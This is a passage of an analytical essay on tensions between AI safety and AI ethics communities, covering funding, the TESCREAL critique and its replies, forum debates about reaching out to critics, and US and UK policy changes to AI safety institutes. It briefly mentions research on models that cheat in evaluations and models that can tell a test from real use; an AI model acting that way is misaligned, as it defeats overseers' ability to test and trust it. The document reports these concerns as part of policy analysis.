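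The summit's programme supports those who say that talk of extinction takes attention from bias. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The British government said it did not mean to minimize bias, but thought other international processes and national governments could handle it better. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable and compare it to a climate summit that concentrates on global warming instead of the loss of habitats, though the comparison works only if someone else does deal with bias.

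American state committees on AI paid more attention to bias than to AI pursuing its own goals. Migineishvili and colleagues found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 of these had published reports. Discrimination and toxic content featured in 61% of the reports, but none discussed AI pursuing its own goals, so fear of uncontrollable AI can hardly have displaced bias in them. The committees treated risks briefly and emphasized AI's benefits instead. All the reports predate the alarm of September 2026, so they cannot show how state politicians responded to it.

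The 2026 International AI Safety Report is a clearer case of extinction risk taking attention from bias, since it dropped bias as a topic but kept loss of control. It is unclear whether ministers rely on the report alone or learn about discrimination elsewhere.

### Money and experts' time

Safety organizations can attract large gifts. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million for work on existential risk. The paper dates this to 2024, citing a news report from that year, but the money may have arrived earlier.

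Ethics organizations usually have much less money, but they continued to receive funding after extinction became news. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, and $1.1 million over two years to Gebru's institute. Both grants were larger per year than Ford's 2021 grants to the same organizations. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

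None of these figures can show whether safety took money from ethics. That would require finding safety donors who would otherwise have funded fairness research. Effective altruists who fund AI safety might otherwise have given to pandemic prevention or global health. Competition is more likely within a government research budget, where a fixed sum for "AI risk" has to cover both fields.

It is also hard to tell whether safety work takes experts' time away from bias. A student who joins a safety organization might otherwise have studied discrimination or worked on advertising at Google. Researchers could ask applicants to safety programmes what else they had considered, which would test this more directly than counting papers.

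### Whether alarm helps both causes

Some people in AI safety believe that alarm about extinction helps with present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* applies a distinction from economics to fears about AI. Butter and margarine are substitutes, because people who buy more of one tend to buy less of the other, while torches and batteries are complements, because people buy them together. Similarly, someone who starts to distrust AI companies because of the risk of extinction may come to distrust their hiring software too.

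In Study 1 by Hoes and Gilardi, people who read about extinction also thought AI more capable of immediate harm. The effect was smaller and no longer significant in Study 3, so it is weak evidence that alarm about extinction draws attention to immediate harms. The result on impact in Study 2 is also weak evidence that such alarm distracts from them.

*If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, published in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, shows how worry about extinction can lead to worry about corporate power. The magazine takes companies' own warnings about extinction as a reason to ask why "ruthless private companies" have so much power over the future. Gebru makes a similar complaint about corporate power but rejects the warnings.

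Safety advocates can also reply that governments manage many risks at once, as when they prepare for floods and still repair potholes. In 2023, Nature's editors wrote that people should stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* responded from a risk management standpoint, questioning why people should not care about both present and future risks.

But shared alarm does not guarantee a law that helps both causes. If frightened voters get a law that makes companies test their products and pay for the harm they do, a job applicant rejected by a biased system may benefit. If they get voluntary standards that cover only biological weapons, the applicant gains nothing, and politicians may feel they have dealt with AI. Gebru expects alarm to produce something like the voluntary standards, while safety advocates who want binding rules hope for something like the law. Opinion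 surveys cannot show who is right, because that depends on how legislators respond.

### Present harms as a cause of catastrophe

Another argument is that present harms themselves make a catastrophe more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make this case in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (AIES conference, 2022), using the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of an existential risk factor. A risk factor may not destroy humanity's future by itself, but it makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. A war between great powers is an example, because it could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

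Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace several routes from existing AI to catastrophe, none of which requires superintelligence:

- Social media companies use AI to recommend posts that hold people's attention, which spreads false information and deepens political divisions. A divided and misinformed public then copes badly with a pandemic or climate change.
- Countries that race each other to develop AI neglect safety, divert resources from other dangers and become more likely to go to war.
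- Large technology companies gain enough lobbying power to block regulation that would reduce the risks.
- Governments use AI to watch their citizens, which could help a repressive regime stay in power permanently. Ord's definition counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe even if everybody survives.

If these routes are real, safety researchers have reasons to work on present harms even if they don't share the ethics community's priorities. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer the routes as a hypothesis and don't estimate how much each adds to the risk. Almost anything that weakens a society, including corruption and bad schools, could count as a risk factor, so calling a problem a risk factor doesn't by itself justify funding work on it instead of research into controlling advanced AI.

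Bias also plays only a small part in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's argument. They argue that a good response to a pandemic depends on public trust, but they don't show that biased AI reduces that trust. One could extend their argument by supposing that people whom biased systems treat unfairly will stop trusting their government and then ignore its advice in a pandemic.

Surveillance links the two agendas more closely, although concern about it does not always favour fairer technology. Buolamwini and Gebru found that facial analysis was less accurate for some groups than for others. If engineers removed those differences, and did the same for the face recognition that police use, fewer innocent people would come under suspicion, but a repressive government would also have a more accurate tool. The risk-factor argument therefore gives safety researchers a stronger reason to support limits on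 surveillance, which many ethics researchers also want, than to help make it equally accurate for everyone.

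## The cost of reaching out to hostile critics

A safety researcher who wants limits on surveillance will eventually have to talk to the ethics researchers who already campaign for them. Very few AI ethics papers attack AI safety (26 in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection). But some of the best-known people in AI ethics, above all Timnit Gebru, think AI safety does harm and have published a long argument for that view.

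### Why the critics are hostile

One complaint is that worrying about extinction is elitist. According to Bristow and colleagues, the reasoning is that biased systems mostly hurt minorities, so people who worry about extinction instead must not care much about minorities. On this view, rich and powerful people fear extinction because it is the only AI disaster likely to reach them. This may be true of some people, but their motives have no bearing on whether the danger is real.

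The other complaint is about ideology. In a 2023 draft, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements. The journal First Monday published the finished paper, *The TESCREAL bundle*, in April 2024. The letters stand for:

- *Transhumanism*, the belief that people should use technology to go far beyond present human abilities and lifespans.
- *Extropianism*, the first organized transhumanist movement, which was most active in the early 1990s.
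- *Singularitarianism*, which expects a machine to improve itself until it is vastly more intelligent than people.
- *Cosmism*, which in its modern form looks forward to settling space and re-engineering the universe.
- *Rationalism*, the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong, whose members try to reason better.
- *Effective altruism* and *longtermism*, the sources of much of AI safety's money and moral argument.

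Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of an online discussion between Gebru and Torres, records how they arrived at the clumsy word "TESCREAL". They were writing a paper about the people behind the push for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task as well as a person. When they mentioned Nick Bostrom, they felt they had to add that he was a transhumanist, had taken part in the extropian movement, expected the singularity, had worked closely with a leading cosmist and had helped found longtermism. Doing this for everyone made the paper unreadable.

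Gebru also explained how she became so hostile. More than ten years earlier, an acquaintance had told her about an effective altruism conference where Peter Thiel, the keynote speaker, said that anyone who wanted to save the world should work on AI. The acquaintance defended this with the longtermist argument that even a minute chance of extinction matters because so many future people are at stake. Gebru thought this ridiculous, but she could ignore it while its believers were on the fringe of AI research. Later they were at the forefront of its funding. She cited Anthropic, which she said had received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruism, and felt that the movement was "preventing me from doing my job". Her complaint was about money and influence, which a friendly letter doesn't address.

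Torres had been a longtermist for many years. They said they had been "a bit oblivious" to the racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people that they found in the movement once they started looking.

### From eugenics to chatbots

Anuja Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarizes Gebru and Torres's paper section by section for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century. Its supporters wanted people with "desirable" traits to have more children and people they considered unfit to have fewer, which would change a population over many generations. The second emerged in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation. Its supporters reject the prejudices of the first, but Gebru and Torres doubt that they are free of those prejudices.

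Transhumanism connects the two waves. According to Torres, twentieth-century eugenicists developed the idea by asking why they should stop at the best human being when they could aim for a superior species. Their successors replaced breeding with technology. Gebru said she had long noticed eugenic undertones in AI but found a direct link only when she read Ben Goertzel. He co-wrote an early book on AGI and, in her account, wanted to build AGI to create "post-humans".

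Gebru and Torres argue that the seven movements also have these features in common:

- They have overlapping members and a shared ancestry in transhumanism.
- They expect either paradise or apocalypse, as some religions do. AGI will solve every problem if its makers get its values right, and doom everyone if they don't.
- They retain the attitudes of the first eugenicists, including a preoccupation with IQ. Gebru and Torres quote prominent members and point to support for Charles Murray, whose work they regard as scientific racism.
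- They have enormous influence, thanks to tens of billions of dollars from current and former billionaires.

Gebru and Torres argue that people who want a machine that can do everything will build systems without a defined task, and that nobody can design proper tests for such systems. Buolamwini and Gebru could test commercial gender classifiers because each had one job and a right answer for every photograph. A chatbot that offers both legal advice and companionship has no such set of answers. Gebru and Torres also repeat two objections from *Stochastic Parrots*, about undocumented training data and environmental damage. The companies that build such systems can present themselves as safety organizations. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about the paper from Gebru's institute, DAIR, accuses the movement of using the language of safety "to evade accountability". Gebru and Torres want engineers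 to build systems with a clear and limited purpose instead.

The history alone proves little. Galton also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which fairness researchers use routinely, and nobody thinks this discredits their audits. Gebru and Torres therefore need to show that the old attitudes have survived. Their quotations show that some leading figures expressed such views, and a Black researcher deciding whether to attend one of the movement's conferences would have good reason to care. But it would take a survey to show how common these views are among safety researchers. The case for worrying about AI also doesn't depend on these views, since neither premise in Häggström's version involves heredity or ranking people by intelligence.

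The argument about testing is stronger, and many safety researchers would agree with it. They worry about models that can tell a test from real use, which is another reason tests can't establish what a general system will do. Some also agree that nobody should be building AGI now. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, yet Torres places him in the same movement as the accelerationists, on the grounds that both imagine much the same future and differ mainly on whether AGI will kill everyone first.

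*Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety from November, takes up the critique and defends this grouping. It argues that fear of an apocalypse has led only to temporary calls for a pause, and otherwise drives people to build AGI before anyone else does. This fairly describes Sam Altman, who signed the statement on extinction while running OpenAI, but not Yudkowsky. The paper also draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter to argue that the "humanity" these movements promise to liberate leaves out Black and marginalized people.

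### Replies to the critique

The fullest reply is *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* by the writer Ozy Brennan, published in June 2024 in Asterisk, a magazine with links to effective altruism. Brennan grants that the label is useful to outsiders. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen disagree about almost everything related to AI, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that intelligent beings descended from us should spread across the stars. Brennan compares an outsider who notices these shared assumptions to a medieval peasant who notices that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections.

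Brennan objects that Torres treats shared assumptions as a single creed. An effective altruist can fear advanced AI without wanting to live forever or colonize space. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the same point by joking that he had never met a cosmist but was apparently great friends with them. The encyclopedia article *TESCREAL* quotes him and cites the political writer Danyl McLauchlan, who said that effective altruists, most of whom want to help the poor, were astonished to be told they were part of a eugenics conspiracy.

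Much of the dispute concerns thought experiments. Yudkowsky once asked whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye, and he concluded that the specks were worse. Torres takes this as an example of a robotic way of thinking that could justify terrible things. Brennan answers that moral philosophers of every kind invent repugnant cases to test their principles, and that Torres has found little evidence that anyone acts on these. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, for instance, consistently advises people against taking harmful jobs for the good they might do with the salary.

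The awkward case is Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who took a job in finance and later committed an enormous fraud. Brennan replies that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud and that every large movement contains people who do wrong. Both points are true, but condemning the fraud afterwards doesn't settle whether the movement's way of reasoning made it easier to commit.

Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who believes AI could kill everyone within thirty years will work on AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change, whatever either thinks about future generations. Bristow and colleagues also traced much of the dispute to different forecasts. But Brennan's argument leaves a large part of the critique unanswered. Brennan admits in a footnote to replying mostly to Torres, and says almost nothing about eugenics or the companies'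 power, which were Gebru's main interests. Brennan ends by accusing Torres of rejecting technological progress altogether. The charge doesn't fit Gebru, who calls herself a technologist and says she only wants to get on with building things.

Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, who write from the left, went further in 2023 and called the TESCREAL idea a conspiracy theory. They argued that each of the movements has a progressive wing that the critics ignore. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the word "conspiracy" was unfair. The reader pointed out that nearly all the labels fit both Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and that people in these communities do defend what philosophers call liberal eugenics, in which parents choose their children's genes without state compulsion.

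The same reader then gave an incorrect example, claiming that *Superintelligence* had a whole chapter on selective breeding. Others checked and found one paragraph, in a section on biological enhancement, where Bostrom sets the method aside as slow and as politically and morally fraught. The reader partly withdrew the claim. In this small case, critics and defenders corrected the record because both were willing to look at the text.

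### The friendly emails

In 2023, LessWrong user Christopher King suggested answering the critics with kindness. In *How to respond to the recent condemnations of the rationalist community*, he argued that the two sides want much the same things. Yudkowsky had called for zero tolerance when police kill unarmed people, and AI ethicists would presumably agree that a machine turning everyone into paperclips would be worse than today's social problems. The two sides disagreed about how likely such a machine was.

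King wrote to Gebru to praise *Stochastic Parrots*, and to her co-author Emily Bender to praise an editorial. He told each that he was sad people in his community had treated her harshly, and that he valued her work even where he disagreed with it. He then invited his readers to send similar messages, partly to balance the cruel ones he feared others were sending. He also wanted safety people to learn from bias research, join ethics groups openly, and take seriously the critics' fears for their physical safety.

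Some of King's readers thought the critics were a handful of people who would never engage in good faith, so the emails would achieve nothing. Another expected the emails to make things worse, because the critics could announce that even rationalists now admitted the critics had a point. A more sympathetic reader warned that someone already suspicious of rationalists could find King's wording condescending and overfamiliar, and could read his advice about joining ethics groups as a plan for infiltration.

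That last warning was a good one. King had written that joining such groups resembled joining AI companies, in that "making them more rational is a good thing". A recipient who looked up his post would have found that sentence, his opinion that the critics were not interested in arguments about the actual risk, and the same closing paragraph in both emails. Fifty such emails would look like a campaign even if one may seem kind, particularly to someone afraid of the senders. King doesn't mention a reply from either woman, so his post doesn't show whether the approach works.

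The sympathetic reader thought that cooperation would come from visible action on shared concerns, such as surveillance, predictive policing and misinformation. This would take far more effort than an email, but it is also harder to fake. A defender of the emails replied that they took so little effort that even a modest benefit, if only to the recipients, would justify them.

One commenter dismissed the critics as "a tiny corner of the internet". Someone later replied that this now seemed "quite obviously wrong", and that it would have been better to reach out more, if only to show that safety people had tried. The reply seems right, at least about the critics' reach, since by mid-2024 the Financial Times and Scientific American had both published articles endorsing the TESCREAL idea, and scholars are still extending it.

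### Who started it

Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about whether the hostility was one-sided. One had often seen ethics researchers attack AI safety and had never seen the reverse, though they granted that their sample was biased. They admired a colleague's attempts at friendship, but advised any safety researcher who tried the same to be prepared for attacks.

One answer was that the exchanges on Twitter leave out most of the history. Safety researchers had worked and socialized with staff at the large AI companies, helped to develop general-purpose models, and made AGI a respectable goal. Ethics researchers had much less influence over these developments but saw harms following from them, and public criticism was one of the few ways they could apply pressure. The people they criticized remembered no earlier quarrel, so the criticism seemed unprovoked to them.

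Much of this is true. Dario Amodei, for example, co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and went on to run one of the most powerful AI companies. But the argument applies less well to a doctoral student in AI safety who has never worked at such a company and may have opposed what it did. Criticism of "AI safety" as a whole will still seem unjust to her.

Other commenters pointed out that ethics researchers do receive abuse, though seldom from safety researchers. It comes from machine learning researchers with no interest in safety, popular writers close to effective altruism, and anonymous trolls. The recipients can't easily tell these groups apart. Safety people can also be dismissive without being rude. One commenter got the impression from their posts that they rated fairness research "somewhere between useless and negligibly positive".

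Several people thought the best opportunity to reach out had already passed. One commenter looked through a list of people who had supported Gebru when she lost her job at Google and found no well-known effective altruists. Another thought that speaking up for her then would have been a very easy way to show solidarity, and might have kept her from becoming such a determined opponent. Nobody can know whether it would have, but signing the petition for her in 2020 would certainly have been easier than winning her trust now.

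### Judging a field by its loudest members

The forum's users also disagreed about whom they would be reaching out to. One complained that people paid too much attention to "loud grumpy twitter people" and had no evidence that most FAccT attendees were hostile. Another listed seventeen fairness and ethics researchers they liked, including Deborah Raji, Arvind Narayanan and Jon Kleinberg, and said that the field's most famous people tended to be the least fair. This user had never seen anyone in AI ethics make a similar list of safety researchers.

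A different commenter divided the critics into two kinds. Some were philosophers who mainly resented the competition for money and attention. Others, such as Gebru and her institute, saw effective altruism as seeking power and providing cover for technology companies. The commenter preferred to work with Gebru's side, even though its members were harsher, because they had more technical skill and could contribute to cybersecurity or model testing. The commenter thought that what a collaboration could produce mattered more than how easily the critics could be won over.

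Others doubted that the division was so clear and expected deep philosophical objections to prevent any useful work. But people who disagree about the far future can still test a hiring model together. One participant observed that this becomes much harder if either of them keeps publicly calling the other sinister or stupid. Even the commenter who recommended a shield found some hope in a project by the researchers Haydn Belfield and Kerry McInerney, but could think of few other examples.

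### Whether to ignore the critics

Another discussion on the same forum concerned Torres, whose articles had by then reached a large audience. Some effective altruists held that ignoring an attack is usually wise, since conflict attracts readers. Others thought that silence had failed. They said that potential allies now believed the movement was evil, and that some had probably taken the lack of a reply for contempt or an admission of guilt. One commenter recommended answers that were "calm, boring, and factual", reasoning that they would never convert Torres but would show readers of Torres's articles that there was another side.

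The commenters had one actual attempt at cooperation to discuss, a holiday fundraiser that Torres had run with Nathan Young, an effective altruist. As far as they recalled, it was for GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. One commenter thought it had done more for the charity's respectability than for either organizer's, and might have made Torres's readers curious about effective giving. Another thought it had made Torres more respectable and that most of the money would otherwise have gone to other causes within effective altruism. Neither had figures on who gave.

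A sceptic asked what reaching out to these critics would involve. Kind words alone would change little, and would be dishonest from someone who thought the critics' proposals were badly reasoned. Effective altruists would be more convincing if they spent money on reducing present harms, but they would first have to show that this did more good than buying mosquito nets.

A commenter who worked on present harms answered with the example of a council where 30% of members care about present harms and 30% about extinction. Neither group can pass a law alone, but together they have a majority. On this view, safety researchers should care more about getting the critics' votes than about being liked by them. The reply was that no real council closely resembled this example.

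### Putting the costs and benefits together

The commenters were often talking about different quantities, and a formula helps to separate them. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured any of its terms. A safety researcher should reach out if

*pB + A > c + qH*

Here *p* is the chance of a good reply and *B* is the benefit of one. *A* is the value of the attempt to onlookers, who may think better of AI safety after seeing it. The right-hand side is the empathetic cost, where *c* is the effort, *q* is the chance that the approach backfires and *H* is the harm if it does.

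Suppose a famous critic has a 5% chance of replying warmly (*p* = 0.05) and her goodwill would be worth 20 units (*B* = 20). Writing to her takes 1 unit of effort (*c* = 1) and carries a 20% chance (*q* = 0.2) of a public row that does 10 units of harm (*H* = 10). The expected benefit from the critic herself is 0.05 × 20 = 1, and the expected effort and harm total 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3. The researcher should therefore write only if the effect on onlookers (*A*) is worth more than 2 units. If no one else is watching, *A* is 0 and the researcher should not write, but an *A* of 5 would raise the total benefit to 6 and justify writing.

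Most of the arguments in the threads are about one or two of these terms:

| Argument | Term in dispute |
|---|---|
| The critics will never engage in good faith | *p* is close to 0 |
| Kind words would not change much even if the critics welcomed them | *B* is small |
| The two groups could pass laws together | *B* is large |
| An email takes hardly any effort | *c* is small |
| Money for present harms could do more good elsewhere | *c* is large |
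| The emails would seem condescending or look like infiltration | *q* is large |
| A reply would give the critics more attention or respectability | *H* is large |
| Others would see that safety people had tried | *A* is large |
| Shared action would be more convincing than friendliness | *p* rises, but so does *c* |

A private email has almost no onlookers, so it fails with these numbers. Publishing the email increases *A* but also makes it look like a performance, which increases *q*. A calm public answer to a published argument avoids some of this problem because nobody expects it to be a private act of kindness.

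The formula also assigns no harm to doing nothing, but those who opposed ignoring Torres denied that silence was harmless. If silence does 3 units of harm because more potential allies come to believe the critique, the researcher in the example should write even when *A* is 0.

The result depends most on whom she approaches. An ordinary FAccT author who has never written about AI safety might have a 30% chance of replying well and a 5% chance of taking offence. If the other numbers stay the same, the expected benefit is 6 and the expected loss is 1.5, even if nobody else sees the exchange. The commenters who discussed Gebru and Torres at length were considering the hardest case. A researcher who wants help with an audit could start by asking someone who has written a good paper on auditing how they did it.

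## The cost of being placed on one side of party politics

Even a friendly fairness researcher can be an awkward ally, because in the United States the fight against biased AI is now associated mostly with one party. Some safety researchers worry that if one party takes up fairness, the other will come to despise it, and that politicians in the second party will then stop distinguishing fairness from safety, since the same institutions often work on both. If that party won an election, it would cut or rename the safety work as well.

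Some opponents of bias work have looked for it at an AI safety agency. In March 2025 Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal group, requested records from the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up to test advanced models. The request covered documents dating back to January 2023 that contained "misinformation", "harmful bias", or "bias" in the same paragraph as "AI".

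The institute also had powerful supporters. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* described groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbying Congress to make it permanent. The doubts it reported among Trump's allies were about regulation. J.D. Vance, soon to be vice-president, had told a Senate hearing that too much regulation would help established technology companies at the expense of startups. Safety researchers would have faced that objection even if they had no contact with the AI ethics community.

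### Britain sets bias aside

At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the kinds of risk that matter. Fortune (2025) reported that the government had also explicitly excluded disinformation, which the release doesn't mention.

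Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". That is consistent with dropping bias only if the institute had never done much work on bias. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, did say that it had focused on security from the start.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained himself in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. He wrote that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported work on reducing discrimination. He also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain couldn't ignore this. The institute therefore left bias to others but kept the possibility of losing control of AI on its list.

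Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said he was deeply concerned that the government had cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would keep working closely with the AI Security Institute. Anthropic had just signed an agreement with the government, so his positive response is a poor guide to what independent safety researchers thought.

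The change came days after a summit in Paris where Vance called for less regulation of AI, and where Britain and the United States both declined to sign the closing declaration. Neither the press release nor Kyle's letter mentions any of this, and the timing alone can't establish that American politics was the motive. If Kyle did want to please the American government, safety researchers lost very little from the change. The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, and its mission is still to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI.

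### The American institute loses "safety"

The US institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It worked with a consortium of companies, universities and other organizations that had signed a research agreement with NIST. In March 2025 WIRED reported that NIST had rewritten this agreement. In the old version, NIST asked members for skills in "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", and encouraged them to find and fix discriminatory behaviour in models. In the new one, it dropped all three terms and asked members to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

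This is the clearest example of officials treating safety and fairness as one cause, because the same edit removed both. By April, the directive against ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners, according to Whitford (2025) in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*.

For a while the institute itself seemed likely to be shut down. In February, NIST staff were preparing for 497 job cuts, which they expected to gut the institute. But the cuts would also have hit the agency's semiconductor work, so they weren't aimed only at AI safety. Fortune pointed out that the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had praised NIST's work on AI at his confirmation hearing.

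On 3 June Lutnick kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) quotes him complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The department told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and left bias out. The focus on "demonstrable" risks could also hurt safety researchers, who often have to argue about systems that nobody has built yet.

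Reactions to the Institute's new name depended on whether people looked at the work or the language. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies on frontier AI, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, thought the name mattered a great deal and saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition.

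On the ethics side, an article in Tech Policy Press argued that fairness concerns had never fared well at NIST. Even under Biden, getting the agency to consider the demands of academics and civil society was "an uphill battle", and the agency often failed to address discrimination adequately. If that is right, the association with safety did little for fairness even while the administration favoured both.

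So far Carson has been right about the testing. In May, NIST (2026) announced wider agreements with AI developers. Under these agreements, companies often hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed, and officials can test them in classified settings. The centre has published research on models that cheat in evaluations, a standard worry in AI safety. It is also taking comments until February 2027 on NIST guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gets from using a model.

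The centre itself is less stable. Its director resigned in July after three months in the job, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). In September Trump decided that the government would call AI "Super Intelligence", as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported, and CAISI became CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same tasks as Lutnick's statement, with "SI" in place of "AI". The administration had dropped "safety" because it sounded like regulation, and it has now adopted the term that AI ethics researchers find most fanciful. In October it was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

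On 29 May 2026, NIST removed the word "safety" from its AI consortium's name and divided the consortium's work among six groups. One deals with chemical and biological security. Another has "Bias Effects" in its title, but its purpose is to make language models dependable enough for intelligence analysts. Its published description covers misinformation, leaks, faulty reasoning and attacks, but not discrimination. It is hard to judge how much the change matters, because FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found no public record of what the consortium had done since its founding.

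Membership in NIST's AI consortium now comes with unusual limits on public speech. The *AI Consortium FAQs* restricts what members may say publicly about the consortium to one approved paragraph about "innovative and secure" AI. Members who plan an opinion article must send NIST the draft for clearance. A chip company can probably accept this, but an advocacy group, whether it campaigns about discrimination or extinction, would be giving up much of its work.

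### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said that day, as quoted in WBHM's *Trump’s new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*. The order itself, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), is more careful in places. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "an existential threat to reliable AI" and gives the term four meanings in the context of AI:

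- suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex;
- manipulating how a model's output represents races or sexes;
- building in concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism;
- discriminating by race or sex.

Agencies may buy only models that meet two principles. *Truth-seeking* requires accurate answers that admit uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* bars developers from building in partisan judgements on purpose, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A vendor can satisfy the second principle by disclosing documents such as the standing instructions it gives the model. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor failed to comply and didn't fix the problem in time, the vendor pays for removing the system. The order allows exceptions for national security and says the government should hesitate to regulate models sold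 privately.

The third and fourth meanings of DEI are in tension. A developer who trains a model to correct for unconscious bias may violate the order, but so may one whose model discriminates. In a résumé experiment, Karvonen and Marks found that leading models favoured Black candidates and women, which is discrimination by race and sex by any definition. A vendor could therefore use a standard fairness test to show that it complies, though it might be wise not to call it a fairness test.

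Trump published his AI Action Plan on the same day. In it, he told NIST to remove misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guidelines on AI risk, but he also recommended investing in research on interpretability and control, two central subjects in AI safety. So the White House distinguished between the two agendas, which counts against the fear that safety work always loses political support when fairness work does.

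The order is still in effect, though news coverage of it has faded. The White House budget office (OMB) issued its instructions on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the deadline, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). They don't bind agencies that use free, open-source models, though agencies should still check such models first. Hickok (2026), a specialist in AI ethics, objected that vendors could evaluate themselves and that existing contracts would get little scrutiny. She was criticizing a rule about bias as too weak, rather than defending "woke" AI.

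Companies also objected. In August 2026 Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia criticized parts of a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The agency, which buys on behalf of other agencies, issued the clause on 1 October after incorporating some of the comments (Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), and it took effect on 19 October (Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). That same month the Pentagon gave its own buyers guidance on the two principles (Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

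### Keeping away from fairness doesn't prevent the label

Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. On 27 February 2026, Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a threat to the supply chain and barred it from government contracts, as Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026) recounts. Trump called it a "radical left, woke company", though its dispute with the Pentagon had nothing to do with discrimination. A president who calls such a company "woke" will hardly care whether safety researchers keep their distance from FAccT.

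The label didn't stick for good. Seven months later Amodei was among the executives who met Trump when he announced his voluntary safety pact.

Safety researchers also face an insult of their own, "doomer". The journalist Jasmine Sun told Qureshi in a podcast interview recorded in June 2026 that the word had become "an extremely effective insult" in Washington. In Silicon Valley it suggests someone who would have vetoed the Industrial Revolution. She thought it put impressionable young people off careers in AI safety, though technical research seemed better protected, partly because eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton had raised the alarm. The insult didn't come from fairness research, so safety researchers would still face it if they broke off contact with ethics researchers.

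### What voters think

Ordinary Republicans and Democrats are closer on AI than their leaders' language suggests. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of each party's supporters were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Gallup asked Americans that year whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans said yes.

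These figures are good news for advocates of safety rules, but they don't show how much support those advocates could lose by allying with fairness researchers. Neither question mentioned race or discrimination, and neither described the same law in two ways. To measure the effect of framing, a pollster could describe one law on testing AI models to all respondents, tell a random half that it would prevent discrimination and the rest that it would keep AI under control, then compare support within each party. If Republican support were much lower in the first group than in the second, and Democratic support barely higher, that would be solid evidence for the fear of a partisan label.

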